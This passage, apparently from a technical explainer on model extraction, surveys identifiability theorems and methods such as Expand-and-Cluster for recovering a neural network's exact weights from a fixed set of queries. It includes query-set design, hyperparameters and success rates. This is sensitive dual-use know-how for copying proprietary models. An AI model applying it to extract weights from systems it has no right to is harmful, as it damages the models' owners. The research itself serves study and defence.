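f(x) = max(0, B₁(x₁) + … + Bₖ(xₖ) − (k − 1))

Each bump is at most 1, so the sum can exceed k − 1 only if all k bumps are positive. The network therefore outputs zero unless each of the k inputs falls in its own narrow range.

If each input can take p values, there are p separate ranges for each input and p^k combinations of ranges, each giving a different network. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of these networks, so in the worst case the copier needs on the order of p^k queries. Image pixels usually have p = 256 values. With k = 3, the network has only ten hidden neurons, but there are 16,777,216 candidates, and 60,000 images rule out at most 0.36% of them. Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is zero until a query falls in the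 right combination of ranges.

This limit applies to functional equivalence. High fidelity is easy to achieve here, because a substitute that always returns zero agrees with the target on all but one of the 16.8 million combinations of the three pixel values. The bound is also a worst case, and ordinary training probably doesn't produce networks of this form. But deliberately training a network to respond to one rare pattern would create a similar one, and a fixed query set would be unlikely to contain that pattern.

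### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians first asked whether a network's exact outputs on all possible inputs determine its weights. Sussmann proved in 1992 that they do for tanh networks with one hidden layer, up to reordering and sign flips of the hidden neurons, provided that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. The early results were limited to a single hidden layer, according to *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019). *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) proves a version for any number of layers.

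Fefferman's theorem has three conditions. All weights must be nonzero. The biases in each layer must be nonzero and have different absolute values. For any two neurons in a layer, the ratio of their weights from the same earlier neuron must not be a fraction with a small denominator, where "small" depends on the width of the layer. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy all three with probability 1.

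Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* sketches the proof for a network with one input t and one output. The proof treats t as a complex number and uses the activation function tanh(z/2), which becomes infinite whenever z is an odd multiple of πi.

1. A first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ is infinite at t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w for every integer m. These points lie on a vertical line at −θ/w, with a spacing of 2π/|w|. If w = 2 and θ = 1, the line is at −0.5 and the spacing is π.
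2. Near each of these points, the neurons of the next layer become infinite at infinitely many points, which crowd ever closer to it. The same happens from each layer to the next, so the number of levels of crowding gives the depth of the network.
3. The spacing of the points in the first layer gives its weights, up to sign. The pattern of crowding around them then gives the weights of the second layer, and so on.

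The argument needs the exact function on a continuous stretch of inputs, and a finite list of rounded answers can't provide that.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the network's output on every input determines the weights, up to reordering and positive scaling. Earlier results covered only networks whose layers never widen, or whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings. Having no superfluous neurons doesn't guarantee that a network's weights are recoverable, because Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region where no neuron is superfluous but infinitely many other weight settings, beyond the usual symmetries, give the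 same function.

A copier can query only a limited range of inputs, and the answers may not determine the weights even when the whole function does. Stock and Gribonval show that this happens with the network |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whose weights can't be determined from any bounded range. Between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, 5 − x) + 2 max(0, x) − 5 also equals |x|, because its first neuron doesn't switch off until x = 5. Stock and Gribonval also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is recoverable from some bounded set of inputs exactly when it is irreducible and has no twins. For deeper ReLU networks, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions, but they require answers across a solid region of the input space. The paper had no equally strong result for a finite set of inputs, and says one would be "a major step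 forward".

The known guarantees for finite sets are local. They rule out other weights close to the target's that give the same answers, apart from rescaled versions, but they don't rule out a very different solution. For example, Stock and Gribonval's two networks with −x and x − 1 compute the same function, yet each is the only solution in its own neighbourhood for some finite set of inputs, again apart from rescaled versions.

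For a network with one hidden layer, no twins and no disconnected neurons, Stock and Gribonval prove that some set of at most (d + 1)(n + 1) inputs gives a local guarantee, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of hidden neurons. For d = 784 and n = 512, the bound is 402,705 inputs. Which inputs belong to the set depends on the weights that the copier is trying to find.

### Checking a particular query set

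Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for any fixed query set and a ReLU network of any depth that returns logits.

1. For each hidden neuron, hold its largest outgoing weight fixed. This removes the freedom to rescale.
2. For each number the target returns, compute the derivative with respect to every remaining weight and bias, and write these derivatives as one row of a matrix.
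3. Compute the rank of the matrix, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows.

If the rank equals the number of columns, the queries determine the weights locally. The test applies to all weight settings except a negligible set, which includes those where a query falls exactly on a kink.

For example, the earlier target max(0, x + 1) can be written as max(0, wx + b) + c, with w = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and the outgoing weight held at 1. The derivatives with respect to w, b and c are x, 1 and 1 when the neuron is on, and 0, 0 and 1 when it is off.

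| Query | w | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows have rank 2 because their columns for b and c are identical, so the answers determine b + c but not b and c separately. The query at −2 raises the rank to 3, which is enough to determine both.

A rank below the number of columns suggests that the weights are not recoverable. Proving this requires showing that a second matrix, with a column for every path through the network, has the same rank. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open how to compute the rank of this much larger matrix efficiently.

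As a quick first check, the query set must return at least as many numbers as there are columns, which is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 407,050 − 512 = 406,538 columns, so a copier who sees all ten logits needs at least 40,654 queries. The 60,000 MNIST images pass this check, since they return 600,000 numbers, but they fail the full test because each pixel that is blank in every image contributes 512 columns of zeros.

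The matrix for this example would have about 2.4 × 10¹¹ entries and take up about two terabytes in double precision. A bigger difficulty for the copier is that the derivatives depend on the target's weights. The target's owner or a researcher who trained the target can run the test, but a copier can run it only on a substitute that fits the answers perfectly. If the substitute passes, no other solution is close to it, but the target could still be a distant solution.

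The same three researchers measured the rank on MNIST in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). The highest rank attainable with any inputs stayed close to the number of weights and biases, while the rank on the training and test images fell as training went on. Corrupted or highly random inputs could reach the maximum rank. Random noise may therefore constrain the weights better than real images do when the target returns logits, although it works badly with hard labels.

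The test assumes exact answers, though. In the small example, queries at 0, 0.001 and −2 give full rank, and so do queries at 0, 1 and −2. If the target rounds its answers to three decimal places, the first set narrows the slope only to between about 0 and 2, while the second determines it to within about 0.001.

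## How can weights be recovered from a fixed query set?

Even when the answers determine the weights, gradient descent often fails to find them. To address this, *Expand-and-Cluster*, the method of Martinelli and colleagues, makes the substitutes wider than the target and removes the surplus neurons afterwards. All the answers come from one fixed query set.

### Why a substitute of the target's own size gets stuck

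Martinelli and colleagues built a target network with four inputs and four hidden neurons and trained 20 substitutes of the same size on its answers. None reached zero loss, although at least 24 exact solutions exist, one for each order of the hidden neurons. On another target, with 16 inputs and four hidden neurons, 2 of 1,024 substitutes reached zero loss.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, so it stops at any point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, even if the loss there is far from zero. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) sort these stopping points into two kinds for ReLU networks.

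In the first kind, a neuron's kink moves outside the range of the queries. Suppose all queries lie between −1 and 1. The neuron max(0, x − 1.2) is off for every query, so its gradient is zero and it never recovers. The neuron max(0, x + 1.2) is on for every query and adds only a straight line. It still has a gradient, so its kink can move back into the range unless its output weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error.

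In the second kind, every kink stays among the queries, but the neurons get stuck in a bad arrangement. For example, two substitute neurons may align with the same target neuron, leaving another target neuron unmatched. Neither can move away without first raising the loss.

How often this happens depends on the target's weights. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three kinds of target:

- Spread-out targets, whose weight vectors point in directions as different as possible. Half the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
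- Random targets, with normally distributed weights and no biases. Most theoretical studies use targets like these.
- Bunched targets, whose weight vectors all lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, with every output weight equal to +1.

They queried each target with 10,000 random inputs and trained many substitutes of the same size as the target. The table shows the share of ReLU substitutes that reached the exact solution.

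| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Spread-out | Random | Bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 8 | 4 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

More hidden neurons make the target harder to match, and more inputs mostly make it easier. The same general pattern held with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), and with tanh.

These figures show that same-size training succeeds fairly often on random targets with four inputs and four hidden neurons, so the 0 out of 20 result reflects the particular target as much as the method. Martinelli and colleagues deliberately made their targets hard by drawing the input weights from −1, 0 and 1, so that many neurons switch on along parallel lines and the output resembles a checkerboard. They also used a different activation function, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

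Randomly initialised neurons point in many directions, so a spread-out target is more likely than a bunched one to have a substitute neuron starting close to each of its own. This may make it easier to copy, although bunched neurons have a strong common component that the substitute could learn first and then refine. Sandbrink and colleagues measured how closely the substitute's neurons overlapped with the target's at the start. For a given target, this overlap predicted better than chance which runs would succeed, but it did not predict which runs would fail through a bad arrangement.

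Whether a copier recovers the weights depends on how it trains as well as on the target. Sandbrink and colleagues analysed two-neuron networks without biases, assuming unlimited data and output weights that stay optimal throughout training. If the target's output weights had the same sign, every run found the exact solution. In ordinary training on finite data, many runs on such targets failed, often because a neuron left the range of the queries before its output weight had changed sign. So they raised the learning rate of the output weights and lowered that of the hidden biases, and more substitutes succeeded on all three kinds of target. Doing the reverse lowered the success rate, and switching to the Adam optimiser did not raise it.

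Another remedy is adaptive querying, or choosing queries in response to earlier answers, which Goldfeder and colleagues used to recover weights with substitutes the same size as the target. *Expand-and-Cluster* instead keeps the queries fixed and adds neurons to the substitute.

### Why extra neurons help

For the target with 16 inputs and four hidden neurons, Martinelli and colleagues compared two approaches that used the same amount of computation. Training 1,024 substitutes with four hidden neurons gave the 2 successes mentioned above, while training 128 substitutes with 32 hidden neurons gave 72.

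Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, offer an explanation based on counting. If a network with three hidden neurons is at its lowest loss but cannot match a four-neuron target, copying one of its neurons and dividing the output weight between the two copies gives a four-neuron network that computes the same function. The new network's gradient is zero, but its loss is not. Gradient descent may slow down near such a point or stop there. Smaller networks generate more of these points in the same way.

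Extra neurons add more points of this kind, but they add exact solutions much faster. Şimşek and colleagues derived formulas for both. The formulas count families of weight settings, where a family is a flat set of points that all compute the same function. With r distinct neurons spread over m places, the number of families without redundant neurons is

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ

where i runs from 1 to r and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. For a four-neuron target, a substitute with five hidden neurons has G(4, 5) = 240 families of exact solutions in which one target neuron appears twice. It has another 120 in which one neuron contributes nothing, for a total of 360. The stopping points come from networks of three, two and one neurons. If each of these has a single stopping point (up to reordering), they number G(3, 5) + G(2, 5) + G(1, 5) = 150 + 30 + 1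 = 181. The same calculation for other widths gives:

| Hidden neurons in substitute | Families of exact solutions | Families of stopping points | Stopping points per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 51 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 287,784 | 6,051 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 42,915,651 | 0.000004 |

The counts fit the experiments, but they don't show how likely gradient descent is to reach either kind of point. Larger networks may also have stopping points that do not come from smaller networks.

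A later paper from some of the same researchers suggests that the duplicated neurons are not themselves the main trap. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that in networks with biases, training hardly ever stops at exact duplicates. Instead it often enters a long, nearly flat channel, where two neurons' input weights become almost equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The pair

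100 tanh(1.01x) − 100 tanh(0.99x)

is an example. It is very close to 2x(1 − tanh²x), which is a new function that no single tanh neuron can compute. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but so slowly that the run looks as though it has reached a minimum. The paper reports channels in all the kinds of data it tested, more often when the function to be learned was rough.

A copier could mistake the two neurons in a channel for duplicates of one target neuron, because their input weights are nearly the same. Large, opposite output weights suggest that they form a channel instead. The paper did not test *Expand-and-Cluster*, so how often channels interfere with weight recovery is unknown.

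### What the extra neurons do

A wide substitute that matches the target exactly has more neurons than it needs, and the surplus can take only a few forms. Consider again the two-neuron target

T(x) = 2 g(x + 1) − 3 g(2x − 1)

where g is now the smooth function that Beiser and colleagues used, ln(1 + eˣ) + 1/(1 + e^−4x). The eight neurons below, with an output bias of −2.386, compute the same function.

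| Neuron | Input weight | Bias | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | duplicate of the first target neuron |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | duplicate of the first target neuron |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 | duplicate of the second target neuron |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | duplicate of the second target neuron |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | zero group |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | −4 | zero group |
| 7 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | zero group |
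| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | constant |

Neurons 1 and 2 have the same input weight and bias as the first target neuron, and their output weights add up to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as in the target. Neurons 3 and 4 match the second target neuron in the same way, with output weights that add up to −4 + 1 = −3. Neurons 5 and 6 cancel each other, and neuron 7 has no effect because its output weight is zero. These three could have any input weights. Neuron 8 does not depend on the input and adds a constant 2 g(0) = 2.386, which the output bias removes. At x = 1, both networks give −0.633.

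Şimşek and colleagues proved that, for activation functions such as g, every hidden neuron in the substitute is either a copy of a target neuron or part of a zero group, and that every target neuron appears at least once. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and assumes that the substitute matches the target over the whole input space. They tested this by training 50 substitutes, each with ten hidden neurons, on a four-neuron target. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and all 500 of their hidden neurons were of these two types.

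Martinelli and colleagues extended the catalogue to neurons with biases, which is where constant neurons come from, and to the usual activation functions. With a tanh target, a duplicate may have all its signs reversed. ReLU, softplus and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) are each the sum of a straight line and a function that is the same for z and −z, apart from a constant in some cases. This allows linear groups, as in the following ReLU network:

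2 max(0, −x − 1) + 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x) + 2

The first neuron has the opposite input weight and bias to the target neuron 2 max(0, x + 1). The next two form a linear group, since together they compute 2x. Adding this line and the output bias of 2 corrects the first neuron exactly:

| x | First neuron | Linear group | Output bias | Total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
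| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The copier can therefore find the line where a ReLU neuron switches, but not which side of the line is active. A substitute may also contain neurons that are on or off for every query, such as those whose switching lines have moved outside the range of the data.

If the loss is exactly zero, the copier can simplify the substitute by hand. Martinelli and colleagues did this for a ReLU substitute with 12 hidden neurons and a target with four. They merged duplicates, deleted zero groups, and used a linear term in place of the neurons whose kinks lay outside the data. They then merged the neurons that pointed in opposite directions and reversed the signs that differed from the target's. The linear terms added up to zero, leaving the target's four neurons.

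### From several substitutes to one network

In larger networks, limited training time and rounding errors keep the loss above zero. Duplicates are then only roughly equal and zero groups only roughly cancel, so one substitute doesn't reveal which of its neurons match the target's. *Expand-and-Cluster* uses the fact that the target's neurons appear in every well-trained substitute, while the weights of redundant neurons depend on the random starting weights.

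1. **Widen.** The copier trains networks of increasing width for a short time each until one gets close to zero loss. This step is necessary because the copier doesn't know the target's size.
2. **Train.** The copier trains N substitutes of that width on the same stored answers, each from different random weights. The loss is the squared error on the logits, and the training continues until it is as low as the copier can get it.
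3. **Pool.** The copier collects the input weight vectors of all the first-layer neurons. For a target with 64 hidden neurons, 20 substitutes of four times the width give 20 × 256 = 5,120 vectors. If the activation function allows sign changes, the copier first reverses vectors where necessary so that one chosen entry is always positive.
4. **Cluster.** Every vector starts as its own cluster, and a program repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The copier keeps the stage of this process with the most large clusters, where large means at least γN members.
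5. **Discard.** Small clusters go, because they come from redundant neurons that the substitutes don't share. So do clusters whose median angle between members is more than β. Constant neurons can form such clusters, since their weights are all close to zero but point in unrelated directions.
6. **Merge.** Each remaining cluster becomes one neuron, with the input weights it has in the most accurate substitute. If that substitute has several copies of the neuron, the copier averages their input weights and adds up their output weights.
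7. **Refit the linear part.** With activation functions such as ReLU, some neurons now have the wrong sign. Each of them adds an error that is a linear function of the input, and all these errors together make a single linear function, Θx + β₀. The copier finds it by ordinary linear regression.
8. **Fine-tune.** The copier runs further gradient descent on the merged network. This also recovers the biases, which Martinelli and colleagues found hard to reconstruct from the constant neurons.

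If the target has more hidden layers, the copier freezes the input weights of the recovered layer and trains N new substitutes for the layers above it, leaving the recovered layer's biases free to change. If a recovered neuron's bias differs greatly across the new substitutes, the copier treats the neuron as an error and removes it. The copier then repeats steps 3 to 7 to recover the next layer. Martinelli and colleagues first tried to recover all layers from one set of substitutes, but the upper layers matched the target's weights only at extremely low losses, and the results were fragile.

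The method has four settings besides the usual training ones. One is the overparameterisation factor ρ, the substitute's width divided by the target's width.

| Setting | Values in the experiments | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overparameterisation factor ρ | 2 to 8 | training gets stuck | each run is slower, and the loss is higher after the same training time |
| Number of substitutes N | 10 to 50 in most tests | redundant neurons look shared | more training |
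| Cluster size γ, as a fraction of N | about 0.3 to 0.9 | redundant clusters survive | some target neurons are lost |
| Largest angle β | from under 1° to 60° | real clusters are thrown away | unrelated neurons survive as a cluster |

Cluster size is counted in neurons, and one substitute can contribute several to the same cluster. With N = 4 substitutes and γ = 0.5, a cluster needs only two neurons to pass, so a pair of cancelling neurons from a single substitute would be kept. A copier therefore needs more than four substitutes. In tests on three MNIST targets with 10, 30 and 60 hidden neurons, five or more substitutes were enough to keep the number of surplus neurons to at most 10% of the target's size.

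γ and β seem to need little tuning. On an MNIST target, Martinelli and colleagues varied γ from 0.3 to 1 and β from 1° to 75°. Only β = 1° prevented recovery.

### Results on synthetic targets

The main test used 150 checkerboard targets with 2 to 32 inputs and two, four or eight hidden neurons. Each target's query set was 30,000 random points, with every coordinate drawn uniformly from a fixed interval. With networks four times as wide as the target, the method recovered 118 of the 150. In 111 of the 118, the number of hidden neurons was exactly right. The other seven had at most four extra neurons, which were easy to recognise because they were zero or constant.

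Martinelli and colleagues count a network as recovered when the error is at most 10⁻¹⁴, about the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Substitutes only twice as wide as the target were enough to recover the four-input network on which all 20 same-size substitutes had failed.

Random noise worked well as a query set, although it had worked very badly against image classifiers in the hard-label experiments. The targets here return a real number for each query, and they have so few inputs that 30,000 random points cover the relevant region thoroughly. No feasible number of random points would do that for images with 784 pixels.

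Most of the failures involved targets with many neurons relative to their number of inputs. With two inputs and eight hidden neurons, even substitutes eight times as wide were still improving slowly after more than a day of training. Such a target divides the plane with eight lines, some parallel and close together, and a substitute needs a neuron on each line. Sandbrink and colleagues' results for two-input targets are consistent with this.

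Copies of two deeper synthetic targets were almost exact, with a loss below 10⁻¹⁰ for both. The copy of the target with two hidden layers had one surplus neuron, and the copy of the target with three had two. Substitutes with the correct architecture, trained directly, never reached a loss below 10⁻² in ten runs.

### Results on image classifiers

Martinelli and colleagues then trained small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and queried each with its training images. The substitutes were four times as wide as the targets. They compared recovered weight vectors with the target's using the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The last column below converts the average distance into an angle.

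| Images | Activation | Target's hidden neurons | Recovered size ÷ target's size | Average cosine distance | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | g | 256 | 1.008 | 0.00021 | 1.2° |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.00013 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.00046 | 1.7° |
| FashionMNIST | g | 64 | 1.04 | 0.000033 | 0.5° |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0015 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | g | 64 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 5.7° |
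| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 0.014 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0024 | 4.0° |

The recovered weights are close to the target's in every row. In high dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost always near 90 degrees apart, so even 9.6 degrees is a strong match. The sizes of the recovered networks match less consistently. The paper's abstract gives the excess size as less than 10%, but it was above 10% in 5 of the 15 experiments of this kind, and the ReLU network copied from CIFAR-10 was nearly twice as large as its target. The size matched best for the function g, which has no symmetries to make recovery harder.

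An average can also hide a neuron that the method missed. For the 64-neuron softplus target on MNIST, the paper reports average distances of both 0.00014 and 0.0108, perhaps from two different runs. In the second result, the worst neuron has a distance of 0.68, or about 71 degrees. It contributes 0.68/64 ≈ 0.0106 to the average, so the other 63 match about as closely as in the first result.

Substitutes the same size as the target also got stuck at high losses on these tasks, and their weights did not resemble the target's. The exception was tanh, where same-size training did comparatively well, so extra width may not be necessary for every activation function.

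The copier doesn't always need the target's training images. Martinelli and colleagues trained a target with 64 hidden neurons on MNIST digits and queried it only with FashionMNIST pictures of clothing. The recovered network had 11% too many neurons and an average cosine distance of 0.00023, about as good as when the queries were digits. Recovering the weights is a stronger result than high fidelity on digits, because the weights determine the target's output on every input. But this is one experiment with one small network, and both datasets consist of grey 28-by-28 images centred on a dark background.

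The largest test of depth used an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. With 50 substitutes, each three times as wide as the original, the method found every layer's size to within four neurons. The copy's loss was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained directly. Martinelli and colleagues also tried a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole image. They treated each of the 16 filters in a layer as a neuron, and described the results as good but preliminary.

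### Why not simply prune a wide substitute?

Pruning, which removes the less important parts of a trained network, seems to be a more direct way to turn a wide substitute into a small one. Martinelli and colleagues compared their method with three pruning techniques on an MNIST target with 128 tanh neurons, using ten training runs for each technique. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The lottery ticket method does this repeatedly, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values each time. OTOv2 removes whole neurons.

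None of the three reached both the target's size and a low error. The first two were not designed to remove whole neurons and never did. OTOv2 does remove neurons, but its small networks matched the target poorly.

Ordinary pruning accepts a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a smaller network, but weight recovery can't accept any. The size of a neuron's weights is also a poor guide to its importance. Neurons 5 and 6 in the earlier table, which form a zero group, have the largest input weights of all and contribute nothing. Martinelli and colleagues suggest that step-by-step pruning also fails because it returns the network to a narrow width, where training gets stuck, before the network has settled on the right neurons.

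### What the method needs from the target and the copier

Martinelli and colleagues say the method works if the target returns either logits or probabilities, but not if it returns only the name of the top class. Their image experiments used logits, so the results don't show how much accuracy the copy would lose with probabilities.

The loss also has to be very low. In the MNIST experiment with 256 hidden neurons, the recovered network's typical error was about 0.0015 per logit, a far closer match to its target than most of the image classifiers in earlier sections achieved. Reaching this error took up to 25,000 epochs of training per substitute, or 1.5 billion image passes over the 60,000 images. These passes require no new queries because the copier reuses the stored answers.

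A low loss on the queries is not enough to recover the weights if the queries leave them undetermined. Beiser and colleagues found that plain MNIST images no longer sufficed for a target with 512 hidden neurons, and they extended the method by changing the query set but not the clustering.

Memory also limits clustering. Beiser and colleagues ran out of memory at 1,024 hidden neurons, on servers with up to 512 GB. Thirty substitutes, each four times as wide as the target, would have 122,880 weight vectors to compare. A full table of the distances between them would have about 15 billion entries and take up about 120 GB in double precision, not counting any working copies.

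## What happens when the target has more weights than there are queries?

The largest network that Martinelli and colleagues recovered had 256 hidden neurons and 203,530 weights and biases, and they queried it with only 60,000 MNIST images. Copying a network therefore doesn't require one query per weight. But the same method failed when Beiser and colleagues doubled the hidden layer to 512 neurons, though two of the ten query sets they tried on this larger target did give them the weights.

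### A good fit and the wrong weights

Beiser and colleagues trained 30 substitutes on the target's logits for each query set. With plain MNIST queries, the mean squared error fell to about 10⁻⁶ for the 256-neuron target and about 10⁻⁴ for the 512-neuron one. They call these losses comparable, although the second is a hundred times larger. Even the larger loss corresponds to a typical error of only about 0.01.

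The clustering step nevertheless kept only about 82 neurons for the 512-neuron target. The average cosine distance between the target's weight vectors and the recovered ones was 0.715, and the largest was 0.903. These distances correspond to angles of about 73 and 84 degrees, while unrelated vectors are close to 90 degrees apart. Even with an average this high, the substitutes may well have found a sixth of the target's neurons and missed the rest. If the 82 neurons were exact copies, and each of the other 430 target neurons were 0.85 away from its nearest match, the average would be 0.714.

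A copier can't calculate these distances without the target's weights, but can test a substitute on inputs outside the query set. Beiser and colleagues used 60,000 FashionMNIST pictures of clothing, which are a stricter check than more digits would be. The mean squared error was about 5, compared with 10⁻⁴ on the digits, so the typical error was about 2.2 rather than 0.01. The test takes another 60,000 queries, which the copier can also choose in advance.

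Beiser and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting. The substitute gives the right answers on the queries but computes a different function elsewhere. Overfitting often means learning the noise in the data, but the target's answers contain no noise.

### Are 60,000 queries too few?

Beiser and colleagues suspect that 60,000 queries are too few to determine the target's 407,050 weights and biases. But each query returns ten logits, so the copier gets 600,000 numbers, which is more than the number of unknowns. The same comparison can be made for the smaller targets they trained on 5,000 digits and queried with those digits. They tried sizes in powers of two and recovered targets of up to 32 neurons this way.

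| Target's hidden neurons | Weights and biases | MNIST queries | Numbers returned | Numbers per weight | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25,450 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.96 | yes |
| 64 | 50,890 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.98 | no |
| 256 | 203,530 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 2.95 | yes |
| 512 | 407,050 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 1.47 | no |

Having only 50,000 equations for 50,890 unknowns fully explains the failure at 64 neurons, but a shortage of equations can't explain the failure at 512. All four results would fit a rule that plain MNIST queries must return nearly two numbers per weight, but four results are too few to establish it.

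Such a rule could hold if many of the equations repeat one another, because similar images give similar equations. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* supports this with measurements of rank, the number of independent equations. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of equal width on 6,000 digits. With 25 neurons per layer, a network has 21,185 weights and biases. Up to that size, 20,000 unseen digits gave almost the same rank as the 6,000 training digits, and that rank was too low to determine the weights. More digits would probably not have helped. In wider networks the larger set gave a higher rank, but both ranks fell further below the number of weights as the width grew.

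Grohs and Trödler (November 2026) prove in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that 2P + 1 queries are enough to determine a related kind of network, a tanh network of any depth with P weights and biases. The network's outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs from a solid region of the input space determine its output everywhere. They also determine its weights, up to reordering and sign flips, unless the network has a disconnected neuron or two neurons in a layer with the same incoming weights and bias (or exactly opposite ones).

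The number 2P + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Two networks of the same shape have 2P unknowns between them. Each new input, unless it is exceptional, lowers the dimension of the set of pairs that compute different functions but agree on every input so far. The dimension drops by at least one each time, so no such pair is left after 2P + 1 inputs. The argument for the output also works for other smooth activation functions of the same mathematical type, including the function g that Beiser and colleagues used.

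For a network with 407,050 weights and biases, 2P + 1 is 814,101. That is far more than the 180,000 queries that eventually worked, so the theorem doesn't show that 60,000 were too few. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain MNIST queries, however many there are, because some pixels are blank in every image and the queries therefore don't come from a solid region.

Grohs and Trödler also prove a bound that helps explain why a low training loss can mislead. If the substitute is within η of the target on every query, its error anywhere in the region is at most η/δ. The constant δ depends on the queries and the allowed range of weights, and the theorem guarantees only that it is above zero. With δ = 0.001, for example, the bound would allow an error of up to 10 elsewhere in the region when the error on the queries is 0.01. Beiser and colleagues saw the typical error grow about 220-fold between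 digits and clothing, but the bound doesn't apply to that result because clothing lies outside the region of the digit queries.

### Moving each neuron across its bend

Beiser and colleagues turned from the number of queries to their content. A hidden neuron's activation function g is nearly flat far below zero and very close to the line z + 1 far above it. For example, g(−10) = 0.00005 and g(10) = 11.00005. The bend between the flat part and the line lies within a few units of zero. If every query puts a neuron's pre-activation far to one side, the answers contain almost no information about where the bend is or how sharply the neuron crosses it.

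The queries should therefore fall on both sides of every target neuron's bend. Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute's neurons "in-bounds" when they meet this condition. For a smooth function like g, some queries should also land on the bend itself. Beiser and colleagues note that with one input, three well-placed points along the weight vector are enough to fit a neuron. But the copier doesn't know the weight vector.

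Beiser and colleagues started from a method in Tian's *Student Specialization in Deep ReLU Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2019), which shifts every data point along each input dimension in turn, far enough to cross a neuron's kink. Tian proves that with this augmentation, the number of samples a one-hidden-layer substitute needs grows only polynomially, under certain conditions on the data and the training. But the polynomial includes the square of the input dimension, which is 614,656 for MNIST. Making one brighter and one darker copy of each image for every pixel would turn 60,000 images into about 94 million queries. Beiser and colleagues call this practically unfeasible and changed all the pixels at once instead.

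When every pixel is changed at random, the effects on a neuron's pre-activation mostly cancel out. If a copier adds independent noise with mean μ and standard deviation s to every pixel, the pre-activation of a neuron with weights w shifts by μ Σw on average, with a standard deviation of s √(Σw²). Noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has μ = 0 and s = 0.577, and noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has μ = 0.5 and s = 0.289. The table shows the resulting shifts for two illustrative neurons with 784 weights each. The weights of both have a standard deviation of 0.05, but their mean is 0.02 in the first neuron and exactly zero in the second.

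| Noise on each pixel | Shift, weights with mean 0.02 | Spread | Shift, weights with mean 0 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 1 | 7.84 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.40 |
| −1 to 0 | −7.84 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.40 |

Suppose an image gives the first neuron a pre-activation of −6, on the flat part of g. Noise between −1 and 1 leaves nearly every copy between −8 and −4, which is still on the flat part. Noise between 0 and 1 moves the copies to about 1.84, which is on the bend. Beiser and colleagues call this second kind of noise biased, and give each image one copy with noise between 0 and 1 and another with noise between −1 and 0. If an image's pre-activation is 8, the negative noise moves it to the bend, at about 0.16.

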